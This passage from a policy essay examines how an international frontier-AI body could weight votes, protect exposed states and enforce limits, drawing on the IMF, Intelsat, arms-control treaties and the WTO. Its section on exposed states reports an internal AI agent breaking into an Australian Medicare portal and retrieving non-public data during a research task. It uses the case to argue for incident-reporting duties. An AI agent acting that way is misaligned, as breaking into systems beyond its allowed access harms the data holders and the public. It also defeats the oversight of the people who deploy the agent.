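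These shares are hard to correct because changing them requires the agreement of states that would lose by it. Even a change that preserves the shares can be delayed. In December 2023, IMF members approved an increase in quotas, the sums that determine each member's contribution and most of its votes. The increase would leave relative shares as they are, but it takes effect only once members with at least 85% of total quotas have consented (IMF 2025). The United States holds more than 15% of quotas, so it can prevent the increase from taking effect by withholding its consent.

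Lawder and Shalal reported in April 2026 that Congress had still not approved the deal. Some Republicans thought it favoured China, because members had also agreed to revise the shares later. In October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was working to get it through Congress, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

A state that has too few votes for a long time may set up its own institution. The Congressional Research Service notes that many people see China's frustration with its voting share in existing institutions as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. A frontier AI body is more vulnerable to this than a bank, because a rival body could approve training runs that the first had refused.

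The EU largely avoids this problem with its population weights because it updates the population figures regularly without a new treaty. An AI body's charter should likewise require it to recalculate the weights every two or three years from published data, and the new weights should apply unless a large majority rejects them. Members would still argue about the data, but a state that expected to lose votes could not block the change by refusing to discuss it.

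### Intelsat and its proposed successor

Under the 1964 interim agreements that established the satellite consortium Intelsat, each member's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that this gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and that its share could never fall below 50.5%. The estimates relied on international telephone traffic but also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Guam.

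Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some European countries had to agree. For some of these decisions, including the budget and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days.

That small reduction had a large effect. If the Europeans voted as a bloc, as they had negotiated, and the other three allies did the same, the United States and Europe each had a Banzhaf index of 0.5 at first, and the three allies had zero. After 60 days, the American index rose to 0.6, Europe's fell to 0.2, and the three allies' rose to 0.2. Europe could delay such a decision but not stop it if the others agreed. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

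The agreements that replaced the interim ones in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system. The Americans had expected to lose influence, and had agreed to renegotiate later in exchange for starting quickly on good terms.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to a joint AGI project that would largely replace private frontier training. The paper describes itself as unfinished and its details as almost certainly wrong, but its voting rules are specific. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and eight other founding members 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

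Votes would be proportional to equity, giving the United States more than half and letting it make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of its eight partners.

Two gaps in the rules could together let the United States make every decision alone. Companies would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the total excluded their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes. It could then reach two thirds alone, and the only remaining check would be the founders' agreement. But the plain-language treaty at the end of the proposal mentions only the two-thirds vote, not the founders' agreement. Adding one sentence to the treaty would fix this.

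China could apply to join later. Even if it bought all 23% of the equity on offer, the United States and the other founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to make every decision without China. Forethought is probably right to expect the United States to refuse China a place among the founders. But a rival is unlikely to give up its own frontier development in exchange for a quarter of the votes and no power to block decisions.

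### A cap on computing weights

Intelsat's later cap is a better model than its first voting rule for a body meant to restrain both host states. If the American share in the four-member example is capped at 40 votes, and the other three members divide the remaining 60 in proportion to their computing capacity, China has 36 votes and X and Y have 12 each. A proposal needs more than 50 votes to pass.

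The United States would have half the power on the Banzhaf index, and the other three states a sixth each. It could pass a proposal with the support of any one of them, while they could outvote it only if all three voted together. China would have three times as many votes as X or Y but no more power, because it could not pass a proposal with only one of them.

In a body of 35, a proposal to lower the training threshold could require the support of 24 members and more than half of the capped votes. The other 33 members could then outvote the United States if China joined them, or China if the United States did, but they could not outvote both. This seems about right, because enforcement depends on both host states, but neither should be able to block the change alone to protect a dangerous project of its own.

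The American government would object that China's share had more than doubled, from 15 to 36. The body could instead divide the votes above the cap equally among all members, though China would then object. The cap might be easier to accept if the charter began with uncapped weights and introduced the cap after five years, as a similar delay helped in Intelsat. But in the 1960s the United States expected its technological lead to shrink, and Forethought points out that it may be less willing to make such a bargain if it expects to become more dominant in AI.

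### Influence that does not appear in the vote count

Some scholars would consider these vote calculations irrelevant. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, argues that international organisations develop informal procedures to keep powerful states involved, because a state with attractive alternatives cannot credibly promise to follow rules that hurt it badly. A PONARS Eurasia report on a talk about the book, also titled *Controlling Institutions*, summarises his view that the United States has 17% of the votes in the IMF but "runs the show".

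Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, describes the arrangement as an exchange. Weaker states get more formal votes than their economic weight would justify, and those votes determine policy in ordinary times. In return, weaker states let the leading states take temporary control when important interests are at stake. Powerful governments can do this without a treaty provision because they have better information, can reach senior officials quickly and can usually count on other states to avoid a quarrel.

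Recent events at the IMF look much like this. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reports that Bessent criticised the IMF's work on climate and gender in 2025, and that the IMF later merged the units responsible into a larger department. The IMF also appointed Bessent's former chief of staff to its second-highest post and, at American urging, lent $20 billion to Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump. None of this depended on the 85% veto. Some of it may have happened anyway, and the person who became the IMF's chief economist had criticised American tariffs, but the pattern is hard to explain by voting shares.

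Informal control would probably be a bigger problem in a frontier AI body. Stone expects more of it where power is very unequal and the leading state's interests change suddenly. Both conditions apply when one country has three quarters of the computing capacity and a new model can change its military plans within weeks.

The best reply is that, on Stone's own theory, formal votes determine policy in ordinary times, so they still matter for annual budgets, testing standards and scheduled changes to thresholds. They matter much less when officials want to stop a particular American training run, because Washington would then go outside the normal channels. Even well-designed vote weights are unlikely to solve that problem.

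The design of an institution can also make informal influence harder. Kaya, who compared the IMF, the World Bank, the G20 and the International Trade Organization, finds that the institutional setting affects how much a state's economic power counts. According to Stone, the IMF's weak Executive Board and secretive decisions make interference easier. Officials with broad discretion are the easiest to influence, and courts are much harder because judges must give legal reasons for their rulings. An AI body should therefore publish its votes, record every contact between a government and the officials handling a case about one of its companies, and let a court review any decision to drop a case.

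Leading states' informal influence can be reduced only so far, because a state that loses all of it may leave. If American or Chinese membership depends on some special treatment, it would be better to write that treatment into the charter, so that the other members at least know what they have conceded. For instance, a host state could have the right to one further technical review of an order against its company, within 14 days and with published reasons, while the training run stayed paused.

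## States that bear the risk without hosting the developers

A state's exposure is how much it stands to lose from frontier AI or from losing access to it. Computing capacity measures how much a state can do about frontier AI, and population and economic output measure its size, but none of them measures exposure. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and no frontier developer, but it runs nearly all its public services online. A model that could break into government computers would endanger Estonia more than it would endanger many larger countries that still rely on paper files.

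Two events in June 2026 show how countries can be exposed to risks from AI developed elsewhere. An American company's AI agent got into an Australian government website, and an American order led to the shutdown of two leading models worldwide. These events are good evidence of who finds out about a problem and who gets to decide what to do. Because neither did lasting damage, they are weak evidence of how bad the worst case could be.

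### The agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

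| Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Some of the delay was Australia's fault, since its officials took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. But OpenAI had sent its warning 29 days after recording the incident, to an address for tip-offs from the public. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the 29-day gap to "validating and investigating the facts". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before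 the email arrived.

Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). A similar delay could matter much more next time. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers used to need about two and a half years to exploit a newly found weakness and now need about ten hours.

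In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not report cyber incidents quickly. These are still only plans, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review behind them asks officials to consider reporting requirements but creates no new duty.

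Australia can fine a company that does business there, but it would struggle to inspect a foreign company's internal tests without the host state's help, and the agent was still in internal testing. The convention that governments adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl accident is a useful precedent. It obliges states to warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and it took effect about six months after Chernobyl. A similar AI rule could require a developer to warn the affected government within 72 hours of discovering an incident, through a contact point that someone monitors day and night. Australia would then have known by mid-August. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, so developers also need a duty to check what their agents have been doing.

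### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought the technique revealed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

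Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. They stayed off for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The company's other models remained available, which limited the harm.

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the order had little to do with foreigners. In Leicht's account, the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the quickest tool available, so allies lost access as "mere collateral damage". If that is right, a treaty clause against discriminating between members would not have helped. The duty to consult should depend on an order's effects, whatever its purpose. A host state that restricts a model widely used abroad could be required to tell the other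 governments confidentially within a day, publish its reasons within a month, and let hospitals and power companies keep using the model briefly if that is safe.

### Harm, access and chokepoints

The Australian breach and the American order affected states in different ways, and a third group of states has leverage of its own:

- States exposed to harm could suffer from a model they had no part in making. They want someone to have the power to stop it.
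- States dependent on access use foreign models in their companies and public services. They want a guarantee that nobody will suddenly switch the models off. In 2024 the United States and China released 73 leading models and the rest of the world 13, according to ECFR's *Capability club*, so nearly every state belongs here.
- Chokepoint states control something that developers cannot easily replace. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes with them.

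Most states belong to the first two groups at once, and the two interests can conflict. If the concern about Fable was justified, the American order protected Australia from attacks and deprived it of a useful tool on the same day. So a single "exposure score" would be a poor basis for votes. It makes more sense to give states specific rights when a specific harm or loss of access occurs.

Chokepoint states can bargain for more, but their leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, fewer chips would be made in later years, but this would not affect a training run on chips already installed. Using this leverage is also risky, because ASML relies on American components, and South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for much of their security.

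Taiwan also cannot sign most treaties. The People's Republic of China took over China's seat at the UN in 1971, and UN agencies have since kept Taiwan out of full membership. Taiwan manages busy airspace but has no seat in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. A charter open only to states recognised by the UN would exclude Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

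An international AI body could cover Taiwan in two ways. The World Trade Organization admits customs territories that run their own trade policy, and Taiwan joined on that basis in January 2002, a few weeks after China. An AI charter could similarly admit territories that run their own export controls. If China refused, a separate agreement could let inspectors count chips at the factory, though it would give Taiwan no vote. The IAEA has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants since 1971 under such an arrangement, which includes the United States.

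### Paying a host state to hold back

Suppose a new limit would cost the leading host state $40 billion in delayed products but prevent expected damage of $25 billion in that state and $75 billion across the other 34 members. The host state would lose $15 billion overall and the others would gain $75 billion, so a majority vote would pass the limit. But the host state would leave the body if leaving cost it less than $15 billion, and the others would then gain nothing.

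If the others pay the host state more than $15 billion and less than $75 billion, both sides are better off than without the limit. With a payment of $30 billion, the host state would gain $15 billion and the others $45 billion. Each of the 34 others would pay roughly $0.9 billion but would prefer to let the rest pay, so the charter should set each state's contribution in advance.

Making exit expensive reduces the payment needed to keep a member. If leaving would cost the host state $10 billion, a payment of just over $5 billion would be enough. However, the host state would still be worse off than if the limit had never passed, and it can foresee this before joining. High exit costs therefore work best when membership brings some other benefit.

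The host state also has to believe it will be paid. If it sees only a 40% chance that the others will pay, a promise of $30 billion is worth $12 billion to it, less than the $15 billion the limit would cost, and it refuses. The others would have to promise more than $37.5 billion. Monthly instalments help because either side can stop as soon as the other cheats. Over twelve months, the limit would cost the host state $1.25 billion a month and it would receive $2.5 billion. But instalments cannot restore a lost lead. A host state that fears falling permanently behind China or the United States will want most of its compensation at the start, when the others have the least assurance that it will comply.

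Compensation can also take the form of access to frontier models. Forethought considers a deal in which American allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them this access. The allies might worry that the United States would break the deal once its AI made it powerful enough to do without them. For that later stage, Forethought suggests a kill switch that would let allies destroy American data centres if they lost access. It sees this as an option only once the world has grasped how much AGI matters strategically. Even then, a kill switch would be dangerous, since a false alarm or a stolen code could start a war. Governments might be more willing to sign an ordinary supply contract that either side can suspend, though it would provide much weaker security.

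Disagreements about harm abroad need not prevent a deal, because the host state only has to know how the limit would affect it. If it thought the limit would prevent only $5 billion of damage at home, it would expect to lose $35 billion, and a payment between $35 billion and $75 billion would still leave both sides better off. The deal fails if the other states are also doubtful and put their own benefit at, say, $30 billion, which is less than the host state's expected loss.

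States will understate their exposure to the risk if they must pay according to it, and exaggerate it if it earns them votes. The host state will probably exaggerate its costs in either case. Independent experts should therefore estimate the harm and the costs before the members negotiate. The charter should also allow payments only for stopping projects that existed when it was signed. Otherwise, a government could start a dangerous project to be paid for stopping it.

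Compensating states for restraint has worked before. In 1911 the United States and Russia owned the islands where North Pacific fur seals bred, while Japanese and Canadian ships killed so many at sea that the herd was collapsing. Under a treaty that year, Japan and Canada stopped hunting at sea and each received 15% of the skins taken on the American and Russian islands. This share gave them a stake in the herd's recovery, and the herd did recover. The arrangement lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941.

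### Seats and votes for exposed states

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining outside national waters, groups members by their interest in the minerals. Its 36-member Council has four large consumers or importers, four major investors in seabed mining, four large exporters of the same minerals from land, six developing states with special interests, and 18 states chosen for regional balance. The consumers, investors and exporters each form a voting chamber, and the developing states from the last two groups form a fourth. If consensus fails, most substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three exporters can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support.

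If the United States and China had their own chamber, and blocking a decision required a majority of it, the two could block a decision together, but either one alone could be outvoted.

A chamber only lets exposed states block decisions. They could stop the body from raising a training threshold, but could not make it restrict a dangerous model. For that, they need a default in their favour. The Seabed Authority's default favours mining. If its expert commission recommends a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. An AI body could instead require the same majorities to approve a training run that its experts had warned against.

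The chambers have protected their members from being outvoted, but they have not helped the Authority finish its rules for commercial mining, which require consensus. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters. The United States had never joined the treaty, so the chambers could not restrain it.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is closer to what states dependent on access need. Sixteen oil-importing countries founded it in 1974, after Arab producers cut off supplies to some of them. Each country had 3 votes, and they shared another 100 according to oil consumption, for a total of 148. An ordinary decision needed 60% of the total, or 89 votes, and half of the equally allocated votes cast. The United States had 51 votes. The other members had 97 and could outvote it, but not if Japan, with 18, took its side.

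The IEA's emergency rules take effect automatically. If the agency's staff find that members have lost at least 7% of their oil supply, members must reduce consumption and share what they have unless a large majority votes against it. Members did not use the full sharing system in the agency's first fifty years. Sweden asked for help in 1979, but the other members dealt with its request informally. Members preferred to release oil from their reserves, which they did together five times between 1991 and 2022. The automatic rule probably still helped, because it gave members a reason to build up the reserves.

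States that depend on foreign models could copy this without the United States or China. They could keep spare data centre capacity and an older model that hospitals, banks and power companies could switch to. If a foreign government cut off a model used by more than a set share of these services, members would have to share capacity within 48 hours. The older model would perform worse, but that would be tolerable for many routine tasks for a few weeks.

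ICAO divides its 36 Council seats into three categories: 11 for the states most important to air transport, 12 for other states that contribute most to navigation facilities, and 13 for states that represent the remaining regions. All members vote on who fills each category, so no country has a permanent seat. Russia lost its seat in 2022 and failed to regain it in 2025. Electing an AI body's council this way would be risky, because a body that voted out the United States or China would lose influence over the main developers.

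An international AI body should also copy ICAO's rule that any member may take part, without a vote, in Council discussions of questions that especially affect it. Australia would have used such a right in September. States that suffer harm can also bring a case to the ICAO Council. Australia and the Netherlands did so about the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and in May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken its obligations. Russia rejected the finding and appealed.

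Very small states can share a seat, as they do on the IMF's Executive Board. The eight Nordic and Baltic countries elect one director and agree on positions together, which gives Estonia a regular part in discussions it could not attend alone. But a director must cast all of a group's votes the same way. Under that rule in an AI body, if five of the eight wanted to lower a training threshold and three did not, the three countries' opposition would not be counted. An AI body could avoid this by letting joint seats split their votes.

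Shared benefits may persuade states that would gain little from a vote. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization because companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under a 2011 agreement, vaccine makers that use the samples promise part of their production in a pandemic, often about 10%. No flu pandemic has tested the promise yet. Developers could likewise promise early access to defensive tools and security fixes to governments that report incidents. This would cost developers little and give poorer states a reason to report weaknesses they might prefer to hide.

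### Market access as leverage

Middle powers, influential states without a leading frontier developer, can also use access to their customers as a bargaining tool. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety requirements. According to PYMNTS's summary, these would include testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share test facilities and incident monitoring, and agree on a common agenda before the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

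In the example above, the host state leaves if leaving costs it less than $15 billion. If losing the European market would cost it $9 billion, Europe alone cannot keep it from leaving. Japan and India might add $4 billion each, bringing the total to $17 billion. But if either keeps its market open, the total falls to $13 billion and the host state leaves. Japan and India therefore each have a strong position when bargaining with their partners, and the American government would know to offer one of them a trade deal.

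Foreign Policy's *Middle Powers Can’t Shape the Global Order* (2026) accepts that middle powers can reduce their risks by cooperating, but argues that this gives them little influence over an order dominated by the United States and China. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Both could be right, since sharing information about attacks requires much less unity than refusing an American product.

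A refusal would also hurt the countries that made it. The reaction to 18 days without Fable suggests that governments would find it hard to keep a better model out for a year. They would do better to block only new releases and leave existing models available. Their own businesses would lose little at first, but the developer would lose sales of its newest product.

The proposal also has a gap. The Australian breach involved an internal agent that was not for sale, so a rule requiring tests of each product before release would not have covered it. The coalition should make access depend on how a company handles all its powerful models, including those it uses only internally, and on whether it reports incidents. Even then, the coalition could not keep out models whose weights anyone can download.

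Leicht raises a more basic objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, where he argues that safety advocates in these countries should turn from global governance to national interests. A government does have to convince its voters that a safety rule is good for them, but prompt warning of a breach and notice before a shutdown are national interests, and a coalition is more likely to obtain them than a country acting alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match the United States or China in technology, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

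Threatening to restrict market access is unlikely by itself to stop a training run that Washington considers vital, but it could well secure audits and incident reports, which cost a developer much less than losing several large markets. Middle powers can also offer neutrality, which the two rivals lack. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that they could serve as independent evaluators and neutral parties when others verify an agreement.

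### Joining and leaving

A charter usually takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and the rule on which states must ratify can give some of them a veto before the body exists. The treaty banning nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named countries. Thirty years later it was not in force and still lacked ratifications from countries including the United States, China and Russia. The Kyoto Protocol instead required ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries that produced 55% of that group's emissions. When the United States, with 36%, refused to ratify, Russia's 17% became indispensable. Russia ratified after obtaining European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in 2005.

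Conditions based on shares of computing capacity would work in much the same way. With 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere, a threshold above 25% could not be met without the United States, and one above 85% could not be met without both countries. It would be better for the body's powers to take effect at different times. Incident reporting and joint testing could begin once any ten members had joined, while limits on training would wait until both main host states had joined. Exposed states would then get some protection early, and neither host state would have to limit training before the other.

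The right to leave makes it easier to join, but a short notice period invites abuse. Canada gave notice under the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011, when its emissions were well above its target. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the end of the period in which it had to meet that target. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave with three months' notice. For an AI agreement, twelve months seems more suitable. A large training run can take less than a month, so all limits and inspections should continue until the withdrawal takes effect. Chips that a state received because of its membership should stay under inspection afterwards, as some nuclear supplies do.

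Opt-outs can keep a reluctant state inside the agreement. A member of ICAO that cannot follow a technical standard must report the difference, and other countries can then refuse to recognise pilots' licences that fall short. Many differences go unreported. The whaling treaty has a worse problem. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling adopted in 1982, so the ban does not bind one of the few countries that still wanted to hunt whales. An AI charter could allow opt-outs from the format of test reports, but not from training limits or the duty to warn another state.

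The founders can also start with a few members and strong powers, or with many members and weak powers. Exposed states will usually prefer the larger group, because a small one would probably consist of host states. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, chose this approach in September when he proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. According to Biometric Update, he would begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports, and 58 legislators from 36 countries had backed the idea by 23 November.

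A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the stricter ones to later protocols, which may take years. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol after about two and a half years. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol after five years, and the protocol took over seven more years to come into force. To avoid a similar wait, Singapore could propose a short protocol on incident reporting and open it for signature on the same day as the convention.

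## Detecting and punishing violations

If one member of an international AI body suspects that a company in another member state is secretly training a model above the legal limit, somebody has to gather evidence, inspect the data centre, decide whether a violation took place, and impose a penalty. The body's charter can assign each step to governments or to independent officials. If one step fails, the work on the others is mostly wasted.

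Frontier AI has no track record of enforcement, so the useful experience comes from weapons treaties, trade and banking. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding limits for AI and an independent body to enforce them. A year later, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that no such agreement existed and that the industry had resisted independent verification more consistently than anything else.

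### Gathering evidence

Governments can look for violations with their own satellites and informants, or leave the monitoring to an international secretariat. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, combines the two. Its monitoring stations record tremors and sound waves and test the air for radioactive particles. Host states own and operate the stations, but the secretariat has authority over the network, and all members have equal access to the data. Members may also use their own intelligence as evidence if they gathered it lawfully. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty, explains that the broad coverage is meant to deter cheating. Although the treaty is not in force, the network has been running for years and picked up all six of North Korea's declared tests.

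National intelligence agencies can investigate undeclared sites, but a government may keep its evidence secret to protect a source or an ally. Other governments may also doubt the evidence it does reveal, with some reason. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons laboratories to the UN Security Council, and the intelligence turned out to be wrong. An independent secretariat is easier to trust, but it tends to see only what states have declared.

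An AI body would depend more heavily on national intelligence than the test-ban organisation does, because a training run, unlike a nuclear explosion, produces no seismic signal. The MIRI draft would combine this intelligence with power consumption data, chip sales records and whistleblower reports. Belfield describes a way to check a chip's location, in which an inspector sends the chip a coded message and times the reply, which takes longer to arrive if someone has moved the chip far away. The secretariat could run such checks itself without learning anything about any model the chip is running.

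No monitoring system will be perfectly accurate. Suppose 5 out of 100 large data centres are hiding a banned run, and the system flags 80% of the guilty ones and 10% of the innocent ones. It will flag 4 guilty data centres and 9 or 10 innocent ones. A flag should be enough to start an inspection, but it is far from enough to justify a penalty.

A suspicious government can also ask for an explanation. The accused state has 48 hours to reply under the test-ban treaty and ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ten days is nearly half the 23 days a very large training run might take. An AI charter should set the deadline in hours and let inspectors prepare while they wait for the answer.

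### Getting inspectors through the door

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty have opposite rules for inspecting a suspected violator. Under Article IX of the convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, which they may do only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 Council members approve it.

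| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop an inspection | 30 to approve an inspection |
| Time for the Council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Result if most members abstain | Inspection | No inspection |
| Votes of the accuser and the accused | None | None |

Suppose 20 members of a 51-member Council vote for an inspection, 15 vote against it and 16 abstain to avoid offending anyone. The inspection would fail under the test-ban rule, which requires 30 votes in favor. It would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, because blocking it would take 39 votes. The IAEA's finding against Iran in June 2025 received 19 of 35 possible votes, so it would also have failed under a threshold proportional to the test-ban rule's, which would have required 21.

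The 30-vote rule was a concession to China, which wanted inspections to be hard to start. Once an inspection is under way, the inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days, according to the treaty text published by the test-ban organisation, the CTBTO. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members vote to end it, but drilling for samples needs a new majority in favour.

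Neither procedure has produced an inspection. The test-ban organisation can only rehearse inspections until its treaty takes effect, and it held its most elaborate rehearsal in Jordan in 2014. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and no member requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. Governments rarely explain such decisions, but several reasons are plausible. The accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. If the accused has had time to remove the evidence, the inspectors may also appear to clear it.

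Syria was the most obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, and a week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target. The convention's timetable would have allowed this, since a state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. An inspection might have taken longer in practice. A separate fact-finding team arrived in Damascus on 14 April with Syria's agreement, but security problems kept it out of Douma until 21 April.

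When governments control inspections, the usual failure is that none of them requests one or too few vote for it. Independent inspectors avoid that problem, but the host government can still refuse them entry, as North Korea did in 1993. An AI charter should copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rule but also let the head of the inspectorate start an inspection without a government's request. The Council could still stop an abusive inspection. Governments that make unfounded requests could temporarily lose the right to make more, as the test-ban treaty allows.

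Host states will also want to protect trade secrets. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason. Belfield suggests that inspectors at a data centre could check a few randomly chosen chips and racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. That would work only if the monitoring had already recorded the evidence. An operator could not move 10,000 chips in twelve hours but could easily delete files, so the chips' records need to be stored where the operator cannot change them.

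### Naming the violator

Inspectors usually report facts, and governments decide whether those facts amount to a violation. After a challenge inspection, for instance, the report would go to the Executive Council, which would also consider whether the accuser had abused its rights. Governments can be reluctant to condemn an ally or a trading partner, so they may well receive an accurate report and still not decide whether there was a violation.

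The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has partly overcome this problem. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), it could send investigators within 24 hours to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but it could investigate whether a particular state had used them only in certain cases. Its fact-finding team in Syria had no mandate to name the attacker. A 2015 Security Council resolution gave that mandate to a joint OPCW-UN team, which blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the joint team's mandate in late 2017.

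Britain and its partners then took the question to the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, or 71, so Russia's opposition did not block it. For attacks outside Syria, the staff can help identify the attacker if the state where the attack took place asks.

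A new OPCW investigation team reported in April 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, but Syria did not do so. In April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and to sit on the Council.

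The penalty was mild and came four years after the attacks. Syria's rulers stayed in power until rebels overthrew them in December 2024, and cooperation began only under the new government. But the OPCW showed that an organisation whose members can decide by vote can gain the power to accuse a member, even when a major power objects. An AI inspectorate should have this power from the start, because creating it during a crisis would take months.

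### A court that ran out of judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes further and leaves findings to independent adjudicators. When one government complains about another's trade rules, a panel of experts hears the case, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. The member states then adopt the ruling by "reverse consensus", meaning it takes effect unless every member present agrees to reject it. Rejection is nearly impossible because the winning government would have to agree to it. Before 1995, adoption required ordinary consensus, which let the losing government block the ruling.

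The weakness was in the rule for appointing judges to the Appellate Body. The body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear an appeal, but each appointment requires ordinary consensus, so any member could block it. American governments of both parties complained that the judges took too long and invented obligations that members had never accepted. From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments. As the judges' terms expired, no one replaced them, and on 11 December 2019 only one was left.

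A government that loses before a WTO panel can now block the ruling by appealing, because the ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending and the appeals court has no judges to hear it. This restores the veto that reverse consensus had removed. Other members have made more than 80 proposals to fill the seats. The EU, China and some others set up a substitute appeals procedure in 2020, but it applies only among the governments that joined, which do not include the United States.

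The drafters of an AI charter could close this gap in three ways. Judges could stay in office until their successors arrive. If members could not agree on an appointment within, say, 60 days, a two-thirds vote could settle it. And if the appeals court could not sit, the first ruling would stand. The last rule matters most because it removes the reason for blocking appointments. None of these rules would have addressed the American complaint that the judges exceeded their powers, so members also need a legitimate way to correct a ruling, such as a three-quarters vote to clarify the treaty for future cases.

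### Who carries out the penalty

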